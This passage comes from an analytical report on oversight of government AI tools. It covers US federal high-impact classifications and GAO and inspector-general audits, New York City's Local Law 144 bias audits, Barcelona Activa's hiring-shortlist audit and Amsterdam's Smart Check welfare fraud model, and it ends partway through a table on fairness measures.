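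If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, OPM considers that this review justifies the decision and that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. OMB says a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so OPM had to add that oversight alone does not exempt a system.

OPM's reasoning works better for applicants an official reviews than for those the official never sees. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, a tool ranks them and an official carefully reads the top 20 applications. The official may have independent reasons for choosing among those 20. The other 380 went no further only because of the ranking, so it seems to be the principal basis for rejecting them. An agency that wants to rely on OPM's reasoning should at least have someone read a sample of the low-ranked applications.

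Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions, but that its advice on evaluating applicants was the "most striking example" of a tool that could strongly affect a decision without triggering any safeguards. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects more broadly that an agency commits a fallacy when it cites human review as a reason to avoid the high-impact label. Her objection is strongest where staff have little time or information of their own, like the investigators in the housing benefit example who saw a score without reasons.

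The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, piloted a model to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency's inspector general, who audits it independently of its managers, considered the pilot high-impact. The managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general starts with the stronger case because OMB presumes that fraud detection is high-impact. The managers could still be right if investigators build each case from other evidence, but the managers would need to put that argument in writing.

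The pilot was also missing from the SBA's AI inventory. All agencies except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies must publish one every year. The SBA published none for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* (2026), and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. In April the SBA appeared among the agencies with no high-impact systems. This was weak evidence that it had none, because it had no process for identifying them, according to the inspector general's September report. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create such a process.

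### Homeland Security's changing inventory

These classifications matter more at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) than at most agencies because it runs border control and immigration enforcement. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department's January 2026 inventory listed 51 active systems as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. DHS had overturned the presumption that another 46 were high-impact, so it had exempted nearly half of the 97 systems that were high-impact or presumed to be.

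One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool's outputs were only standardised addresses and not a principal basis for any decision. That reasoning is plausible if officers check an address against other records before they visit, but if they go straight there, the output largely determines whom they visit.

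The high-impact label did not guarantee that safeguards were ready either. ICE had used Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records, since May 2025. As of January 2026, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment and had no fail-safe or appeals process for it.

DHS missed the April deadline and published an update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact systems. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, also without giving a reason, although it had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are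 exempt only if they are limited, and ten months is a long time for a pilot to run.

Other changes made the inventory more transparent. DHS reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact and disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. It also retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to evade immigration authorities while their cases were pending. The public did not learn how accurate the score was during its seven years of use.

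### What inspectors and auditors found

In a report on 28 September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the independent watchdog for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined the impact assessments for five of the tax agency's AI uses. One had documents describing how its data was tested, and the other four had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

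Five cases are too few for a reliable agency-wide rate, and missing documents do not prove that the tests were never done. IRS managers said they had checked the data, and admitted that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk. But an independent reviewer cannot assess an undocumented test, and a colleague who takes over the system cannot repeat it. The IRS agreed to standardise its procedures and promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to comply or stop using them.

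Much of the IRS's AI is also missing from its public inventory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the supreme audit institution of the United States, works for Congress. Its March 2026 report on the IRS, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted 126 active AI uses as of June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, leaving 61 for the public inventory. GAO also found that the IRS's internal inventory did not include every way the agency was using AI, according to the report's summary.

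GAO reached a more favourable conclusion about DHS, finding in February 2026 that the department's January inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reported this finding and added that the entries contained little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools performed. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

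A complete inventory entry can still describe an unsafe or inaccurate system. The January entry for Mobile Fortify reported that several safeguards did not exist. Even if they all existed, readers would not know how often the app names the wrong person. In 10,000 scans, an error rate of 1 in 200 would produce 50 false identifications, while a rate of 1 in 20 would produce 500. The inventory would be far more useful with a field for measured error rates.

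### GAO's framework for auditing AI

GAO has its own set of criteria for looking beyond the inventory, the AI Accountability Framework. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, testimony to Congress by a GAO director, sets out its 31 practices under four principles:

| Principle | Practices | What an auditor looks for, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Clear goals, skilled staff, technical specifications |
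| Data | 8 | Documented sources, reliability, possible bias |
| Performance | 9 | Results against defined metrics, for each component and the whole system |
| Monitoring | 5 | Whether the system remains reliable and relevant over time |

Agencies can use the framework when they design or buy a system, and auditors can use the same practices to assess the system later. In the housing benefit example, an auditor applying the data principle to the fraud model would ask whether past investigations had concentrated on certain households. The performance principle would require the city to have chosen a measure of success before launch, such as the share of flagged claims with real errors. M-25-21 overlaps with much of the framework, but GAO's practices give auditors more specific points to check.

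GAO used the framework to audit a DHS cybersecurity tool and found two problems that a reader of the department's AI inventory could not have discovered. DHS had not ensured that the data used to develop the tool was reliable, and one of the two cybersecurity uses in the inventory was not AI. DHS did not verify whether its inventory entries were correctly labelled.

GAO also audits OMB's guidance. For a March 2026 report on privacy, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO convened 12 experts and, from the challenges they identified, selected ten that OMB could reasonably address. OMB's guidance gave direction on two, workforce skills and the ability to expand AI use with privacy protections, but did not fully address the other eight. GAO also found that the guidance does not specify the types of known privacy risks that agencies should consider when they set their privacy policies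 for AI, so an agency could follow the guidance and still overlook one of them.

### When agencies withhold records

GAO had trouble getting records for an 18-month data security audit concerning the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, whose teams had access to agencies' computer systems. The audit, which ended in September 2026, was not about AI, but GAO would need the same cooperation to inspect a model's training data or test results.

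FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's requests. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission supplied some information but withheld the rest, citing pending lawsuits or the nature of the material. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration also gave incomplete answers, and its lawyer disputed GAO's authority to conduct an audit requested by a committee's senior minority-party member. GAO replied that it had a statutory right to the information in every case.

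GAO usually negotiates for records. It offers to protect sensitive records as strictly as the agency must, and says this has worked before, including with three of these agencies. Its auditors can also piece together what they receive. In this case they established that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, but not how much access they had. When the evidence is incomplete, GAO can tell Congress which questions remain open and who refused to answer, as it did here. Section 716 of title 31 of the US Code also lets the head of GAO formally demand records and eventually sue for them, though the system in question may be out of use before the lawsuit ends.

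Inspectors general may get information more easily because they work within the agency. SBA managers discussed the loan fraud pilot with their inspector general, but the agency ignored GAO's questions about DOGE. The comparison is weak evidence because DOGE was far more politically sensitive, but it suggests that Congress should not rely on GAO alone to check federal AI.

### The case for lighter rules

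Supporters of lighter rules argue that agencies have been too slow to adopt AI, and that the delay gives the public worse services and higher costs. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed a widening gap in adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". OMB wants safeguards proportionate to the risk, so that staff do not spend months on paperwork for a tool that can do little harm.

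OPM applied this argument to hiring, warning that avoiding AI may be harming the efficiency and quality of recruitment. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that every hiring tool was high-impact. He argued that AI that complements human judgement leads to better outcomes, FedScoop reported.

The argument is strong where the alternative to AI is a slow or error-prone human process. If a tool helps doctors find cancers they would otherwise miss, a six-month delay can harm patients, just as a bad tool can. According to Harris, VA officials told GAO that existing federal AI policy could obstruct the adoption of generative AI and that security authorisations delayed purchases. OMB's impact assessment already requires agencies to consider the effects of not using AI.

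But the argument is a better reason to make checks quicker than to skip them. The IRS said it had already done the data checks that it failed to document, so writing them down should have taken little time compared with building the models. OPM itself reminded agencies that labeling a tool high-impact does not forbid its use. Staff shortages can also slow adoption. GAO found that staff cuts at the IRS had left too few skilled employees to support existing AI tools or develop new ones.

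## Bias audits of hiring systems in New York City and Barcelona

US federal agencies largely choose how to test hiring tools for bias, but New York City sets the method by law. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain hiring software must have an independent auditor calculate how each demographic group fares, and publish the figures. The law also covers city agencies, but most of the evidence about it comes from private employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI systems.

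An August 2026 audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, examined the whole process from vacancy to shortlist, including the decisions staff make before and after they use the software (Galdón-Clavell, 2026, *Applied and Filtered*).

### Who needs an audit in New York

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify job applicants or employees seeking promotion. The job must normally be linked to an office in the city. An employer needs an audit even if the tool only helps decide who gets an interview. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

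An audit is required only if the tool also "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rule, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. For example, an employer that gives a CV-scoring tool's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a written test 30% each, needs an audit. Another employer using the same tool, but weighting the score at 30% and the interview and test at 35% each, does not need one unless it lets the score overrule the rest. As with the federal "principal basis" test, the organisation using the tool is the first to decide whether the rules apply.

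The law protects only employees being considered for promotion and people who have applied for a specific job. An employer can use AI without an audit to search a database of CVs or to choose whom to invite to apply.

An auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. But New York City does not approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool for its customers to use, so a company with a stake in the result can pick the auditor.

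The audit must be less than a year old. Before using the tool, the employer must publish the audit's date, the source of the data and, for each group, the number of people, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or ethnicity was unknown. Applicants who live in the city must receive at least ten business days' notice that the employer will use the tool. The notice explains how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

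### How the impact ratio works

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats this calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women or Hispanic men.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the 50 highest scorers and 40 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

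One of the city's worked examples shows why the combined groups matter. Among 2,571 applicants, women have an impact ratio of 0.979, and no racial or ethnic group falls below 0.84. But Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, because the employer selected only 7 of 17. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90.

The city lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An auditor could therefore omit the lowest ratio in this example, although the published summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish this exception because it can exclude the groups most vulnerable to bias. Their concern is reasonable, but a ratio that one decision can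 move from 0.79 to 0.90 is weak evidence on its own. Auditors could publish it with a margin of error, or combine several years of data for small groups.

### The 0.80 benchmark

The "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines from 1978 treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 men and 80 women, the women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

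Neither Local Law 144 nor the city's detailed rule sets a minimum impact ratio, and according to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. In one of the city's examples, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply and a rejected applicant might use the figure in court.

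A fixed pass mark would also have problems, because it would ignore the number of applicants. In the example with 100 men and 80 women, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six even if both groups had equal prospects. With ten times as many applicants and the same ratio, it would very rarely arise by chance. A large employer could also stay above a pass mark of 0.80 despite a serious gap. If it selected 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,400 of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85, but it would have selected 600 fewer women than men. Ferrara (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors should replace fixed thresholds with statistical tests that account for group size.

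The benchmark is also losing its official status. NT Lakis reports that the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its regulations on 31 July 2026, after a Justice Department opinion against them. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. Employers can still be liable under federal law for practices that disadvantage one group without good reason.

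New York's formula does not depend on these guidelines, because the city wrote it into its own rule. The racial, ethnic and sex categories in Local Law 144 are less secure, because they come from a workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that report and, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), voted in December to do so. The city may need to write its own list of groups to avoid a dispute over which ones the law still covers.

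### Why missing audits do not prove violations

Wright and colleagues looked for the law's early effects between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students covered 391 employers. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers about anything missing.

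The researchers found audit reports for 18 of the 391 employers they checked (5%) and notices for 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice. The researchers drew the 391 at random from a list of 511, mostly firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top internship providers. They had also added employers whose audits they found in a pilot study, which probably raised the 5% figure. The results may not apply to low-paid work, where employers may use different tools.

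The 5% is not a compliance rate, because an employer without a report may be acting legally. It may use no such tool, or may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be breaking the law by using a covered tool without an audit, or by keeping an unfavourable audit private. A job seeker cannot tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had avoided using its tools for New York jobs in order to comply.

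Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can confirm that some employers comply, but cannot establish how many do not. Galdón-Clavell later described the 391 as "covered employers", which the original research does not support.

Employers also have a reason to publish only good results. A poor impact ratio could help someone sue them, and the possible damages could exceed the city's fines. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. The tools may have produced few large gaps, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

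### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier count of 9 in 386, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.80 to count towards the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

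Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 500 men but only 120 of 500 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. The auditor pools these applicants with 9,000 from other employers, which selected 1,800 of 4,500 men and 1,710 of 4,500 women. The pooled ratio is about 0.92, and a woman who applies to the first employer cannot find the 0.60 figure in the report. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published it.

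If there are too few real applicants for a statistically sound audit, the auditor may use test data, as auditors did in 16% of the reports. The city sets no standards for such data. Some audits used randomly generated scores, which will usually look fair whatever the tool does. Such an audit gives no evidence about the tool, and an employer that presents it as proof of fairness is engaging in audit washing.

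Real applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits had some of this information missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. For each group, they assumed that every person with unknown details belonged to it, then calculated the selection rate if the employer had chosen none of these people and if it had chosen all of them:

- lowest rate = known selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)
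- highest rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

In the example with 24 of 80 women selected, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 24/100 if none of them were selected, or as high as 44/100 if all of them were. With the men's rate at 40%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.10. Across the audits that disclosed how many people had unknown details, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 under these assumptions.

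That is a worst case, which assumes that all the applicants with missing demographic data belong to one group. This is unlikely. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had a similar demographic mix to the known ones. Auditors could narrow the range further by publishing how many applicants with unknown demographics the tool selected, which the city does not require.

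### The state audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief public auditor, published a compliance audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the bias audit law. The Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

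The department relied mainly on complaints. When the state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Applicants were also unlikely to complain if they did not know that an employer had used a tool. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the state auditors reviewed the same material, they found at least 17 potential problems. These were not confirmed violations, and one company may have had several, but a few borderline cases cannot explain so large a difference. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

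Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department kept incomplete records and did little proactive enforcement. Their employer carries out Local Law 144 audits and DLA Piper advises employers on complying with the law, so both could gain business from tougher enforcement. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write clearer procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools.

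Interviews and demonstrations should help with the problem Wright and colleagues identified, because an official can ask how much weight an employer gives to a score. A public register of audits would help outsiders. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports, and sometimes discovered that a new audit had replaced the old one at the same web address. They recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcement agency, which would publish them all and keep the old versions.

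### How Barcelona Activa produces a shortlist

Barcelona Activa matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. Its staff use TalentClue, a commercial platform, to search the candidate database. Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages and looked for the points at which bias could enter:

| Stage | What happens | What is missing from the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends a job description | Any review of whether its requirements exclude people unfairly |
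| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes charge of the vacancy | A way to compare different analysts' decisions |
| 3. Search terms | The analyst chooses filters and keywords | The keywords chosen |
| 4. Search | The analyst runs the search on TalentClue | The filters used and the platform's matching logic |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns a set of profiles | Who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst reviews profiles and selects candidates | Reasons for choosing or rejecting each person |
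| 7. Employer | The employer interviews candidates and decides | Systematic data on the outcome |

Neither Barcelona Activa nor the auditor had access to TalentClue's matching and ranking methods or to any fairness tests by the vendor. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. If women rarely appeared in the results for a job, the agency could not tell whether the platform had ranked them low or an analyst had filtered them out.

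The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so one person can appear many times. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with Barcelona's workforce, then calculated shortlisting rates by sex, age, education, origin, salary and type of contract.

### What the Barcelona audit found

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's. The shortlisting stage looked less equal:

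| Comparison | Shortlisting rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, salary under €15,000 | 9.53% and 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Women and men, €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% and 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Women and men, over €24,000 | 6.74% and 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% and 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% and 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Non-binary candidates and men | 3.51% and 11.89% | 0.295 |

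The gaps appeared in better-paid and full-time work. In the middle salary band, a shortlisting rate of 7.56% for women would have met the 0.80 benchmark. The highest band was above the benchmark, but about 140 fewer women were shortlisted for every 10,000 entries than if they had matched the men's rate. Both gaps deserve investigation, even though only the middle band fell below 0.80.

Women were also matched to vacancies with lower minimum salaries, averaging €16,492 compared with €17,639 for men. Women's matches had lower minimum salaries in 15 of 20 sectors, and the gap was statistically significant in 12. This suggests that the overall gap was not due only to women and men working in different sectors.

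The result for non-binary candidates is much less certain because it comes from only 285 entries. At the men's rate, about 34 of these would have led to a shortlisting, but only 10 did. If the entries are independent, chance is unlikely to explain this difference, but a few people who appear repeatedly could account for many of the entries. Barcelona Activa forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this is weaker evidence because forwarding was rare for everyone. At the 0.518% rate for Spanish candidates, there would be a 23% chance that none of the 285 entries was forwarded.

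People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were absent from the data. They may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records before the audit. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the agency could quickly check for the last one by comparing the audit data with its original database.

### How a combined figure can hide a gap

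A comparison of all women with all men can look fair when women are at a disadvantage in some jobs and concentrated in others where more candidates reach the shortlist. These invented numbers show how:

| Jobs | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-salary | 60 of 600 (10%) | 28 of 400 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Low-salary | 64 of 400 (16%) | 96 of 600 (16%) | 1.00 |
| All jobs | 124 of 1,000 (12.4%) | 124 of 1,000 (12.4%) | 1.00 |

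The women did worse in mid-salary jobs and no better in low-salary ones. The totals match only because more women were in the pool for low-salary jobs, which had a higher shortlisting rate for everyone. Conversely, if most women seek the most competitive jobs, their overall rate can be lower even when every employer treats men and women equally.

Combining years can hide changes in the same way. In Barcelona, the shortlisting gap between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%. If the gap had only halved with them, it would still have been about 3.3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved, for reasons the data do not show.

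Galdón-Clavell goes too far in arguing that an audit limited to overall selection rates, such as one under Local Law 144, would have found the system non-discriminatory. New York's formula applies to people whom a tool helps "move forward", so an auditor could have applied it at the shortlisting stage and seen the gap in 2017. The city also requires results for combinations of race and sex, and does not ask the auditor to declare a system fair. Her criticism is stronger on pay, age and contract type, which Local Law 144 leaves out.

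Breaking the data into more groups also increases the risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 sectors at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one significant difference by chance, even if no real differences exist. In Barcelona, women's share changed significantly between the matched candidates and the shortlist in five sectors, falling in four and rising in healthcare. Chance is unlikely to explain all five, but a surprising result in only one sector would be a reason to collect more data before blaming an analyst or the software.

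### What the data cannot settle

Galdón-Clavell's data do not cover qualifications, skills or work experience. She therefore could not compare equally qualified candidates or use error-rate measures of fairness, which require knowing who was suitable for each job. She treats the findings as signs of possible unfairness and does not claim to have found the cause.

Some of the study's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that gender is missing from 24% of records, but entries for men and women, more than 240,000 each, make up about 97% of the total. The 24% may refer to candidate profiles rather than entries. Men's shortlisting rate is 11.89% overall but below 9.5% in every salary band, so the salary comparison must leave out many entries with higher rates. The mid-salary result may not hold for those entries.

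The figures on national origin need even more caution. The study reports lower shortlisting rates for foreign candidates than for Spanish ones, but origin is missing from 14.5% of records and there is no information on language skills. It also puts the size of the non-EU group at 242 and the share forwarded to employers at 0.077%. One person in 242 would be 0.41%, so the two numbers cannot refer to the same group of entries.

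The finding of near parity in hiring has a weakness too, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect outcomes after it sends a shortlist to an employer. If employers report only some hires, the true shares of women and men hired could differ from those in the data.

An EU research project funded the Barcelona audit and limited its scope to bias and fairness. Galdón-Clavell founded and runs Eticas, which sells bias audits and audit software, including a product for Local Law 144. Her case for auditing the whole process and monitoring it continuously would also create more work for firms like hers. This is no reason to dismiss the figures, but an independent reanalysis of the data would make them more convincing, particularly where they seem to conflict.

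### Auditing the tool or the whole process

An audit of a hiring tool is easier to repeat and compare than an audit of the whole hiring process. The auditor needs the tool's outputs and the applicants' demographic details, and anyone who applies the same formula to the same data gets the same result. If the tool favours men, the employer knows which product to fix or replace. But the audit cannot show whether a manager ignored the tool's recommendations or whether the job description discouraged women from applying.

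An audit of the whole process is closer to what candidates experience and can find gaps that arise when several decisions combine. But it needs more cooperation and better records, and may not show what caused a gap. The lower shortlisting rate for women in Barcelona could have come from employers' requirements, analysts' keywords, TalentClue's ranking or differences in experience.

Barcelona Activa's current records would not support a proper audit of the tool either. An auditor must know whom TalentClue left out to be able to calculate a selection rate, and nobody recorded this. The platform might not need an audit under New York's rules, because analysts use it to search a database of registered job seekers who may not have applied for the vacancy.

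Saving each search, including its filters and the candidates it excluded, would make both kinds of audit possible. Galdón-Clavell also recommends that public agencies require access to a vendor's documentation and test results before deploying its product. An agency has the most influence at that point, because the vendor still wants the contract.

An auditor could then create pairs of candidate profiles that differ only in gender and run the same searches on both. If TalentClue ranked the paired profiles differently, the agency would have direct evidence against the platform. If it ranked them equally, the auditor could examine the analysts' search terms and shortlisting decisions.

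## Amsterdam's test of a welfare fraud model

Smart Check was a machine-learning model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November. Before the live trial, the city assessed the model's effects on human rights, brought in outside reviewers, tested for bias and consulted welfare recipients. Rotterdam, by contrast, told reporters that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

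Most of the figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in which the newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains the methods of its 2025 investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from releasing individual records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests on the real data and gave them totals for each group. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the numbers largely matched the city's internal reports.

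### What the model replaced

A caseworker looks at every application for welfare in Amsterdam and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. Investigations can delay payments. More than half find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main article of the journalistic investigation.

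Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since recipients must repay any benefit they should not have received. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts, ahead of catching as many fraudsters as possible.

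The model was an "explainable boosting machine". It learns how each input relates to the outcome and adds up the inputs' contributions, so staff can see which ones raised an applicant's score. It used 15 inputs, including income, assets, housing, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcode. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

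The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a model trained on this data will tend to score ordinary applicants too high unless someone corrects for the difference.

### Checks before the live trial

The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, an AI impact assessment, an information security check and the IAMA, a Dutch assessment of an algorithm's effects on human rights. The IAMA is separate from the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act. The entry also describes human checks in which one enforcement officer would decide whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate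 it, and an employee from another department would make the final decision.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, advised the city on welfare. Officials first presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021.

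In response to the council's comments, the city reduced the number of inputs to the model and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age. After two more meetings, the council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop. It argued that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

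At that rate, the city would have to score 1,600 people to find at most 48 cases of fraud. The city also wanted to catch honest mistakes before they became debts, so counting only fraud understates the possible benefit. But the council had asked whether the benefit justified scoring everybody who applied, and a bias test cannot answer that. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" on the model's design and use but omits its call to end the project.

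### How to count a wrong flag

The impact ratio ignores whether a system was right to select somebody, while error-rate measures take account of mistakes. The Barcelona auditor lacked the data for them, but Amsterdam had investigators' findings to compare with the model's flags. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
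|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | Flags as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

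The city chose to equalise the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. The false positive rate might have been a better choice, because it measures the risk that an applicant who has done nothing wrong will be investigated. That risk was 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, while the false positive share was only 1.3 times as high.

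The law does not clearly settle the choice either. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists often cannot tell where such measures match the legal test for discrimination.

An invented example shows why the measures conflict. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, but group A has twice as many true cases:

| | Group A | Group B |
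|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| True cases the model catches | 100 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
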